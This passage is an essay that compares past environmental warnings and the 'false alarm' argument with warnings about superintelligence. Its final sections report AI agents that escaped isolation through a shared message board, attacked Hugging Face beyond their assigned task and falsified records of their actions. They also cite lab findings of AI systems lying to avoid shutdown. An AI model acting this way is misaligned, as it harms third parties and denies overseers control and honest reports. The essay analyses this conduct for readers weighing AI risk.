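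In 2018 the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. News outlets ran headlines saying the world had twelve years to avoid catastrophe. A few months later the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change, though she later said she hadn't meant it literally. The IPCC's 2030 date was a deadline for the emissions cuts needed to meet the 1.5°C target. Missing it means a warmer world, but no particular event is due that year.

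People also mistook the worst case for the expected one. The IPCC used several scenarios for its 2013 assessment. In the highest, RCP8.5, the planet warms by more than 4°C by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as the high extreme of a range, much like Hansen's Scenario A, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", so readers could reasonably take its consequences as a forecast of what would happen without new laws.

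Warnings about particular places can be mistaken for warnings about the whole world. In September 2026 a UN report on exceeding 1.5°C warned that "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* makes clear that this referred to small island states, where another five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 may double flooding. That is a matter of life and death for people living there, but it implies nothing about whether civilisation will survive.

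Officials also add to the confusion. UNEP projected 2.3°C of warming if countries kept their pledges. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called this progress but said the pledges "still point to climate breakdown", according to the United Nations' *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (2025). "Breakdown" has no agreed meaning, so nobody can check whether he was right.

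Some academics did predict catastrophe. Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice specialist at Cambridge, predicted in 2012 that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016, but more than four million square kilometres remained at the low point of both summers. The IPCC's 2013 assessment projected a nearly ice-free September at around mid-century, and only for the highest emissions. In 2018 Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, wrote of an "inevitable" near-term collapse of society in a paper that spread widely online. Wadhams's failed forecast is the more useful one to remember because he was an expert on the subject. Even an expert's forecast is weaker evidence than an assessment that many scientists have had to agree on.

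The assessments did not forecast collapse. This doesn't prove that collapse can't happen, but it does mean that anyone counting failed climate predictions has to record who made each one and whether it was a forecast, a deadline or a worst case.

### The treaties and the emissions

Climate diplomacy, like the diplomacy over acid rain, began with a framework agreement that required no definite cuts. In May 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and many signed it at the Rio de Janeiro summit in June. The convention, which almost every country joined, committed its members to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Rich countries also set a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

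The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 introduced binding targets, requiring industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on those terms, and the United States never ratified it. China became the largest emitter in the mid-2000s. The countries that stayed in met their combined target, but largely because heavy industry had collapsed in the former communist states. That collapse had also helped to bring down sulphur emissions there.

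The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Every country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The common goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C (Hindustan Times, *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*, 2026). The United States has since formally withdrawn.

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. At those rates, emissions in 2025 would be roughly 60% above their 1990 level. By contrast, American power plants cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about 95% between 1990 and 2022.

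Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was almost the same as in 2024, but it doesn't show that emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, and the rise was offset by a fall in emissions from land, partly because wildfires had been unusually bad in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion. The United States had the largest increase in 2025, which NDTV attributes to growing demand for electricity and a rebound in coal power. The rebound also raised American sulphur emissions that year.

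### How far the projections have fallen

Each year UNEP estimates how warm the world will be in 2100 if governments continue their current policies, and if they also carry out their pledges. The first row below comes from Apolitical's *Off target*, the next two from the abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, and the last from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

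| Year of estimate | Warming by 2100, current policies | Warming by 2100, pledges carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | nearly 4°C | |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their long-term promises of net-zero emissions, warming would reach about 2.1°C. (Harlan's figure of 2.6°C for current policies is slightly lower than UNEP's, but tells much the same story.)

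Projected warming for this century has fallen by more than a degree since 2015. This cuts the further warming expected beyond today's 1.4°C nearly in half, from about 2.6°C to 1.4°C. But progress has recently stalled. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025, and the projection based on pledges got worse in 2026. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) attributes the worsening to the American withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions. New pledges from other countries made a negligible difference.

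UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Because UNEP is part of the UN system that runs the treaty, independent evidence would be useful. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, an OECD review, provides some by pooling about 450 estimates from 187 studies of policies already in force. Most of the policies lowered emissions, and the median effect was a reduction of about 5% a year compared with no policy. The results varied widely, and they can't be added up into a world total because each study covers a particular policy and the emissions it applies to. The review shows that climate policies can cut emissions, but not how much of the fall in projected warming is due to the Paris Agreement.

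The other main cause is cheap clean energy. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts from around the time of the agreement. The Hindustan Times quotes Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, as saying that solar had grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago, and that renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world.

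The fall in the price of solar panels is hard to separate from policy. It was partly deliberate, unlike the cheap rail freight that happened to help the United States cut sulphur emissions. Germany and other countries subsidised solar power generously while it was still expensive, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and prices fell as they produced more. A country that now installs panels purely because they are cheap is benefiting from those earlier policies, even if it has no climate policy of its own.

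Part of the fall in projected warming may also be due to the original forecasts being too high. Forecasters in 2015 expected fossil fuel use to grow faster than it did. To the extent that they were simply too pessimistic about coal, the world was never heading for 4°C, and neither diplomacy nor solar power prevented it. None of these sources separates the effects of policy, technology and forecasting error, so claims that the summits or the market prevented a degree of warming go beyond the evidence.

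### Being right, being heard and getting action

The response still falls far short of what governments said they wanted. UNEP's lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%. "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions," Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, said in a statement quoted in *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026).

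Governments knew about the warnings of global warming. They founded the IPCC, approved its summaries and, in 1992, accepted in a treaty that greenhouse gases were a danger. The warning about temperature was right, but they acted on only part of it. With acid rain, governments in Europe and North America eventually acted on nearly all of the warning about lakes, which was also right. West Germany began cutting emissions almost at once in response to a warning that its forests were past saving, even though that warning turned out to be wrong.

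Governments may therefore fail to act on a true warning, and their response is poor evidence of whether a warning is true. People who cite Hansen in support of Coxon are relying on the record of the forecasts, which is good for temperature. The climate summits are part of the record of the response, and anyone who cites them as a model for controlling AI has to explain why emissions are still at or near their highest level 34 years after the first treaty.

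## The argument that earlier alarms proved false

Acid rain did kill fish, and most of the old climate models forecast temperatures fairly well, yet acid rain and climate change regularly appear on lists of false alarms. Writers who distrust warnings about superintelligence often start with such a list and add AI to it.

### Who makes the argument

Lists of supposed false alarms are older than the public fear of AI. The Economist's *Forecasters of scarcity and doom are not only invariably wrong* (1997) began with Thomas Malthus, who in 1798 expected Britain to starve, and then covered oil, metals, acid rain and global warming. The magazine accepted only one environmental scare from the previous thirty years, the harm that the pesticide DDT did to birds of prey and a few other predators.

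Ridley's *A history of failed predictions of doom* (2012), a longer version of his Wired article, covers chemicals, diseases, population and resources. Some of the forecasts he collected were badly wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine became rarer. One study estimated that the human form of mad cow disease could kill up to 136,000 people, but by 2012 the disease had killed 176 people in Britain.

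Others have since applied this record to AI. James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington research institute, put it most bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". McKenzie (2023), in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, a guest post for the Pessimists Archive newsletter, compared Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, likened the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, which people expected to make computers fail at the start of 2000.

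The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) argues that educated people have an endless appetite for doom, and that when interest in climate alarm collapsed, AI prophets such as Hinton took its place.

The most detailed history is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Later fears concerned radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming.

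Landau-Taylor sees the same stages in each alarm. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, and nobody announces that the catastrophe is no longer expected.

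An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine founded by the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, took a similar view after Coxon's resignation. Its author suspects that "doomerism" is a general condition of our time, and that people keep finding new disasters to expect without asking why doomerism attracts them.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. For at least a century, people have repeatedly warned that some technology or industry would soon cause a catastrophe.
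2. The catastrophes did not happen.
3. They did not happen because the warnings were mistaken.
4. The warning about superintelligence is another warning of the same kind.
5. So it is probably mistaken too.

Few of these writers would accept the whole argument. Landau-Taylor says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and Pinker says that Y2K does not show every warning to be a false alarm. They also disagree about which alarms were false. Pinker counts climate change and nuclear war as real and unsolved problems. Lewis accepts the danger of nuclear war but counts environmental fears among the panics. Landau-Taylor thinks neither nuclear war nor warming would destroy civilisation, while the Hinternet treats war as the one danger that might justify a doomer's outlook. Readers therefore have no agreed record of false alarms that they could simply apply to AI.

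### Whether the alarms failed

An alarm can prove false because there was no danger, or only because the harm was smaller than the worst forecast. The lists mix the two kinds. Ridley himself concludes that some of his cases came partly true, that people averted others by acting, and that some were wholly imaginary.

Even the old alarms that people now laugh at were partly right. The blogger algon33 points out that revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses and that mechanical looms did put textile workers out of work, though the harm was smaller than people feared and the benefits were larger. Lewis counts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid killed 7 million. That figure includes only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone. The prediction is also a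 poor example of a false alarm because it warned of a pandemic in the year Covid emerged.

The most systematic check of this argument is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most of them from a handful of books by critics of regulation.

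They then set two conditions for a genuine false positive. A government had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. (They borrowed the phrase from the IPCC, for which it meant 67% to 95%.) For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national ones if there were none, and then papers in journals. Counting the verdicts in their full list gives these totals:

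| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain, ozone loss, global warming |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

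The other three genuine cases were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and extra maize planted in 1971 against a blight that did far less damage than expected.

This is a problem for the claim that all the alarms were false. The critics had chosen the cases themselves, including asbestos in schools and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

But four out of 88 is not the share of alarms that were false. Hansen and Tickner excluded the false scare about the MMR vaccine because governments kept recommending the vaccine, but it should count in a measure of how often alarms are wrong. If all the unregulated and unsettled cases were false, the total would be 47 out of 88. That is too high, since the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The true figure for this list is somewhere between 5% and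 53%, a range too wide to be of much use.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox criticised an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He objected that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under its criteria, for example if a reported statistical link were treated as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

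A more important limit for the comparison with AI is that a risk could count as "real" without being as large as people claimed. Acid rain qualified because it had harmed some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States. That harm shows acid rain wasn't imaginary, but it doesn't support journalists' claims that a third of Germany's forests were dead or dying. Nearly all the cases also concern chemicals, food and medicine, and none is a warning of human extinction.

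In January 1976 a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new swine flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. The government's advisers unanimously backed vaccinating the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a suspected link to a rare nerve disease, and the pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, given what scientists knew at the time and how many people might have died.

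They have a point, because the advisers were responding to a chance, not a certainty. If someone correctly gives ten separate disasters a 10% chance each, about nine of them will not happen. Hubinger's figure for extinction within the next decade was "more than 10%", so even he may well think that people will probably survive the decade. If they do, that alone won't show whether his estimate was right or wrong. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether his percentages are accurate.

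### Averted dangers and imaginary ones

In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter whether people remembered being told for years to panic about the hole in the ozone layer, until everyone suddenly stopped mentioning it. Thousands of people replied that this was because governments had banned the chemicals that caused the hole.

Those chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and spray cans. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, and ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chemists published the warning in 1974, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production. Walsh's remark is a clear example of the preparedness paradox.

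Ridley disputes that ozone was a danger averted. He wrote in 2012 that the hole had stopped growing before the ban took effect and had not shrunk since, and that a few scientists thought others had misdiagnosed the cause. Carbon Commentary's *Matt Ridley says we are apocalypse junkies* (2012) replied that he was dismissing chemistry that had won a Nobel prize. Ridley's observation about the hole was roughly right at the time, but it does not count against the chemistry. CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years, so chemists expected the hole to linger. In 2016 researchers reported the first clear signs that it was healing, and a UN assessment published in 2023 projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066. A NASA team calculated that without controls two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

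Sceptics can fairly reply that "we averted it" can excuse any failed forecast. Pinker compares the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug to a salesman of elephant repellent who points to the absence of elephants as proof that his product works. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, the computers kept running, and the programmers took the credit. But many countries and small firms that had hardly prepared had no serious trouble either.

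Countries that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug also had few serious failures. This is good evidence against the predictions that aircraft would crash and reactors would melt down. It is weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste, because unprepared countries often depended less on computers and used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

So people can sometimes tell an averted danger from an imaginary one. Several kinds of evidence help:

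- Researchers can test the cause separately from the forecast. Chemists showed in the laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone, and Schindler's group acidified a real lake.
- Harm that has already begun should ease when people remove the cause, and at the speed that the explanation implies. Rain became less acid within years, while the ozone hole will take decades.
- Places that did nothing should fare worse than places that acted. The Y2K panic fails this test.
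- The forecaster should have said in advance what would prevent the harm. Ridley quotes Ehrlich as saying that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs", so Ehrlich's defenders can't credit better crops for their absence.

The estimate of what would otherwise have happened to the ozone layer comes from a computer model, because there is no second ozone layer to compare. AI presents the same difficulty. If governments restrict the most powerful systems and no catastrophe follows, some people will say the restrictions worked and others will say there was never any danger, and no direct comparison will be able to settle the dispute. The best available substitute is to test smaller cases, such as whether current models misbehave less when developers apply a safeguard. Those tests can show that a safeguard works on the models tested, but not what a superintelligence would have done.

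It also matters why a danger passed. Resources for the Future's *On Prophecies of Environmental Doom*, a reply to The Economist from an institute for environmental economics, conceded that the prophets had a very bad record. It said forecasts about metals and oil failed because of how markets work. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, find substitutes and dig new mines. Air pollution has no such price, and American air became cleaner mainly because Congress passed a law in 1970, partly in response to dire warnings.

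The price mechanism that ended the metals scare gives no reassurance about AI, because an AI system does not become more expensive as it becomes more dangerous. A column in The Spectator Australia suggests a different safeguard: companies will take care because a rogue chatbot escaping from their laboratories would destroy their businesses. Two months after the column appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and this did not destroy OpenAI's business.

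### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a given way. To estimate how likely a house is to burn down, an insurer looks at similar houses. The method works well because there are many houses, insurers record all of them, and it's fairly clear which ones are similar. Warnings about the end of the world are few, the record of them is incomplete, and it's unclear which ones are similar.

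Landau-Taylor groups superintelligence with technologies that people expected to destroy civilisation, none of which has done so far. It could also be grouped with encounters between a more intelligent species and a less intelligent one, such as the encounter between modern humans and the Neanderthals, who died out. Both groups contain few cases, each has a feature in common with superintelligence, and neither is obviously the right one to use.

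The Spectator tries to link the two alarms with the theory that AI prophets replaced climate prophets, but the dates do not fit well. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger of superintelligence in the early 2000s, and Bostrom's book appeared four years before Greta Thunberg began her school strike. The columnist may still be right that the same readers moved from one fear to the other. That would explain why a documentary about AI found an audience, but it is not evidence about what AI will do.

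Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the best-known reply to the false-alarm argument, which is that in other cases people were right to worry or did not worry enough. His examples include tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* consists entirely of such cases. Doctors reported radiation injuries in 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, decades before governments did much about it.

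Alexander argues that anyone who cites past panics must first show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show. He also points out that an example is weak evidence if the person citing it went looking for it. If a supporter of one army tells you that it has good tanks, you learn almost nothing, because every army is good at something.

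Alexander then applied the objection to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a useful warning against calling superintelligence impossible. He now saw that it has the same form as the argument he was mocking, since it uses one expert's mistake about physics to suggest that other experts might be wrong about AI.

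A single example of either kind can refute only a claim of certainty. Alexander thinks few people claim certainty, but some do. Lewis, for example, wrote that the question was not whether the people warning of extinction were right, "since they are not". Rutherford's mistake is a fair answer to Lewis, and Ehrlich's is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that AI will kill everybody.

Suppose somebody did compile a complete record and found ten alarms. Three were false because the danger never existed, four concerned real dangers that people averted, and three concerned real dangers that went on to cause harm. A sceptic and a campaigner could each truthfully claim seven of the ten, because both would count the four averted dangers. The sceptic would add them to the false alarms as disasters that did not happen, and the campaigner would add them to the three disasters as alarms that were right.

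Judging from this record, the chance of harm is 70% if nobody acts and 30% if people respond about as well as they did before. Citing the seven non-events as a reason to do nothing is a mistake, because four of them depended on somebody acting.

The sceptic's count of disasters that did not happen does have the advantage that anyone can check it, whereas the campaigner's count of correct alarms depends on judging what would have happened if nobody had acted. If two of the four averted dangers were imaginary, the campaigner's count falls from seven to five, while the sceptic's is still seven.

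Suppose the sceptic lists only the non-events. The list has seven entries, all failed predictions, and it would look the same if thirty disasters had struck instead of three. People compile lists of failed predictions in roughly this way. Grist's *Apocalypse or bust* says Ridley's format also leaves no room to judge each case properly, though it accepts his point in most of them and objects mainly to his treatment of climate change.

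People have used the false-alarm argument for long enough that its own record can also be checked. In 1997 The Economist called global warming "the mother of all environmental scares", said the question was still unsettled, and ended its survey of failed predictions by asking whether readers would believe the next one. Readers who dismissed the warming forecasts would have been wrong, because temperatures continued to rise. In 2012 Ridley followed his account of swine flu, bird flu and SARS with the claim that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely, eight years before the Covid pandemic.

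Sceptics about AI have also made poor forecasts. Alexander's 2026 open letter to Pinker reviews Pinker's past statements on language models. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. These errors do not show that Pinker is wrong about extinction, but anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky because Ehrlich was wrong about famine should be at least as troubled that Pinker was wrong about AI.

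### Why nobody has seen an extinction warning come true

The fact that no warning of human extinction has ever come true does not show that the danger was small. It would be true however great the danger had been, because nobody would be left to report a correct warning. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. In the same way, a study of old buildings that includes only those still standing will overestimate how well people used to build.

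If a new technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone on each of a thousand planets, and a 90% chance on each of another thousand, people would survive on about 990 of the safer planets and 100 of the more dangerous ones. Historians on all of these planets could write that no extinction warning had ever come true, so they could not tell from that fact alone which kind of planet they lived on.

Most of the survivors live on the safer planets, so some philosophers conclude that survival is some evidence of safety. Others reject that step, arguing that a person could never have observed anything except survival. Even if the first group is right, surviving earlier technologies is evidence about the safety of superintelligence only to the extent that superintelligence resembles them.

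None of this makes extinction more likely. Anyone who predicts the end of the world can use the same reasoning to explain why the prediction hasn't been refuted, so it can't count in favour of any warning. It also applies only to disasters that would kill everybody. If hundreds of millions had starved in the 1970s, many people would have survived to see that Ehrlich was right, so his failure is ordinary evidence against his forecasting method. Disasters that kill a tenth or a half of humanity would also leave survivors, so if a technology could cause those as well as extinction, a long period without any would be a good sign.

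The record of earlier alarms is weak evidence about AI because the warning concerns what a superintelligence would do, and nobody has built one. Several of the older alarms were also never tested. Landau-Taylor includes cobalt bombs, which were meant to spread long-lasting fallout, but notes that nobody built any. He also includes nuclear winter, though there has been no nuclear war since 1945. His better evidence against nuclear winter is that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 did not rise as the theory predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. Unlike a list of past fears, this evidence tests the supposed cause, whether or not it settles the matter.

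The Second World War tested Baldwin's prediction. He was right about the danger of bombers, which destroyed whole cities, but he overestimated how much they would destroy, since European civilisation survived.

### What the record does support

The lists of failed predictions are good evidence against trusting precise dates. Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s, President Carter warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, and Wadhams expected the Arctic summer ice to vanish by 2016. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" deserves the same suspicion. A person can strongly doubt the date and still worry about the danger, since a catastrophe in 2045 would be no better than one in 2029. Predicted dates can also be too late, as Pinker's doubts about language models show, so this is a reason to widen the range in both directions rather than simply add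 twenty years.

The earlier false alarms also support discounting the most extreme forecasts. When many people make predictions, the most frightening one usually gets the headline, and it is more likely than the others to be too high, even if the forecasters are right on average. This is a reason not to treat Irving's 50% as typical. But the superforecasters' 0.38% is at the other end of the range, and the history of environmental alarms doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

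Ridley concluded from his list that people had too often ignored the possibilities between disaster and nothing, a more modest lesson than many of his readers drew. For AI, this is a reason to pay more attention to catastrophes that people could recover from, such as an attack carried out with AI's help. The superforecasters in the study reported by the Irish Times thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was over five times as likely as extinction.

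A long run of false alarms still can't bring the probability close to zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for someone who knows nothing except how often a thing has happened before:

chance that the next warning comes true = (warnings that came true + 1) ÷ (all warnings + 2)

After ten false alarms, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being true, or about 8%. After a hundred, it gives about 1%. The rule is crude because it assumes that the alarms are alike and ignores everything else people know about AI. But the record alone would justify Lewis's confidence only if it were very long and its cases were very similar. Even a 1% chance of extinction would be worth considerable effort to reduce.

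False alarms can do serious harm. McKenzie recalls that fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Pinker blames the arms race of the 1960s on a mythical "missile gap", and notes that the American government justified the invasion of Iraq by the mere possibility of a nuclear weapon. These cases are a reason to prefer measures that a government can reverse, and to ask for much stronger evidence before taking drastic ones.

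Critics can also reasonably ask anyone who predicts doom what would change their mind. McKenzie quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people accept that the reasoning was wrong. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, which protects him from Ehrlich's mistake but makes Brand's question harder to answer. He and others could answer it without giving a number of years, by saying which results in increasingly capable AI systems would show that developers can control them.

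Sceptics also need an argument about AI itself, and Ridley at least has tried to give one. In the Rational Optimist Society's *How we'll prevent an AI apocalypse*, he argues that no single AI will take over because many will compete for the same resources, as viruses do. He may be wrong, since competition among AIs could still harm people. But unlike a list of past scares, his argument gives researchers a claim about AI behaviour to test.

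## The argument that earlier warnings proved right

The vindicated-warning argument starts from the warnings that came true. Acid rain did kill fish, and the planet has warmed about as much as most old models implied for the greenhouse gases people emitted. Bregman and others conclude that AI scientists deserve the trust that climate scientists should have had. In full, the argument is:

1. Scientists warned that pollution would acidify lakes and warm the planet, and they were right.
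2. AI scientists now warn in the same way that superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone.
3. So AI scientists are probably right too.

The first premise is true of those two forecasts. But Ehrlich, Wadhams and Ulrich were scientists too, and their most alarming forecasts failed, so a warning isn't reliable just because a scientist gave it.

The second premise is clearly true if it means only that prominent AI scientists are worried. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But the argument works only if the AI warnings rest on evidence similar to that behind the successful pollution forecasts. Those forecasts had four kinds of support: a theory of the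 cause that researchers could test separately, direct measurements, predictions that people could compare with the results, and agreement among experts who had checked each other's work.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the risk is serious or that the disaster will happen. The argument supports at most the first. If Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is right, the danger is enormous, but extinction may still be unlikely.

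### Testing the mechanism

Physicists can measure in a laboratory how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, and the same physical laws will apply in the atmosphere in 2100. Schindler's group could add acid to a lake and see which organisms died.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has four steps. Companies build a superintelligence, they fail to give it the goals they intend, it finds power and survival useful for the goals it has, and people cannot stop it. Researchers can test the second and third steps on existing models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, some by lying and cheating. It also says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal on their own) will follow instructions.

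People who worried about superintelligence had predicted this kind of behaviour, so the results count in their favour. But the experiments are weaker evidence than Schindler's. He tested a real lake at the acidity he was worried about, whereas nobody can test a superintelligence. Unlike lakes, models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, which they increasingly do. A dangerous model could therefore look safe, and a harmless one might misbehave because it treats an artificial test as a game.

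Nobody has a comparable theory for the fourth step. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the political scientist Peter Katzenstein, quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel as saying that she knows exactly which physical laws each molecule of air must obey, but that there is no equivalent for human beings. There is none for a superintelligence either. People who think it would defeat us rely on general reasoning about intelligence and on comparisons such as the one with the Neanderthals. Their reasoning may be sound, but nobody has an equation for how much control we would lose with a given gain in AI ability, whereas the Charney group could estimate how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide would cause.

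### Measuring the danger

Climate scientists measured both the cause and the effect. Keeling recorded the rise in carbon dioxide, and thermometers recorded the rise in temperature.

AI researchers have plenty of measurements of increasing capability, the supposed cause of the risk. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On a test of PhD-level science, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Like Keeling's curve without the temperature record, these results show that capability is increasing but not how dangerous it is.

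AI test results are also less trustworthy than Keeling's record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what government experts see. Scientists who doubted Keeling's measurements could set up their own instruments, but those who doubt a company's safety results usually have to ask the company for access.

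The nearest thing to a measurement of the effect is a record of incidents in which AI systems escaped control. The most serious so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents working in parallel, and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

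The agents seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Others studied how to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

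The incident is strong evidence for the second step of the case for extinction. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing score, much like the boat-racing model that circled for points. The incident is also some evidence for the third step, since the agents gained access to other computers and hid their actions to get that score. Unlike most laboratory results, the incident involved a real victim, and nobody had told the agents to attack that victim.

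It is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR found no sign that the agents' main aim was anything more ambitious than passing a test, and the agents spent days on an attack they did not need. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, so their behaviour doesn't show how often agents would do such things in ordinary office work. Most of the agents in the test never used the message board. The fourth step concerns a system far more capable than these.

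METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had over a thousand very long records to review and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The broad facts seem secure, but the motives of the agents under investigation are harder to establish.

### Checking the forecasts

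In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

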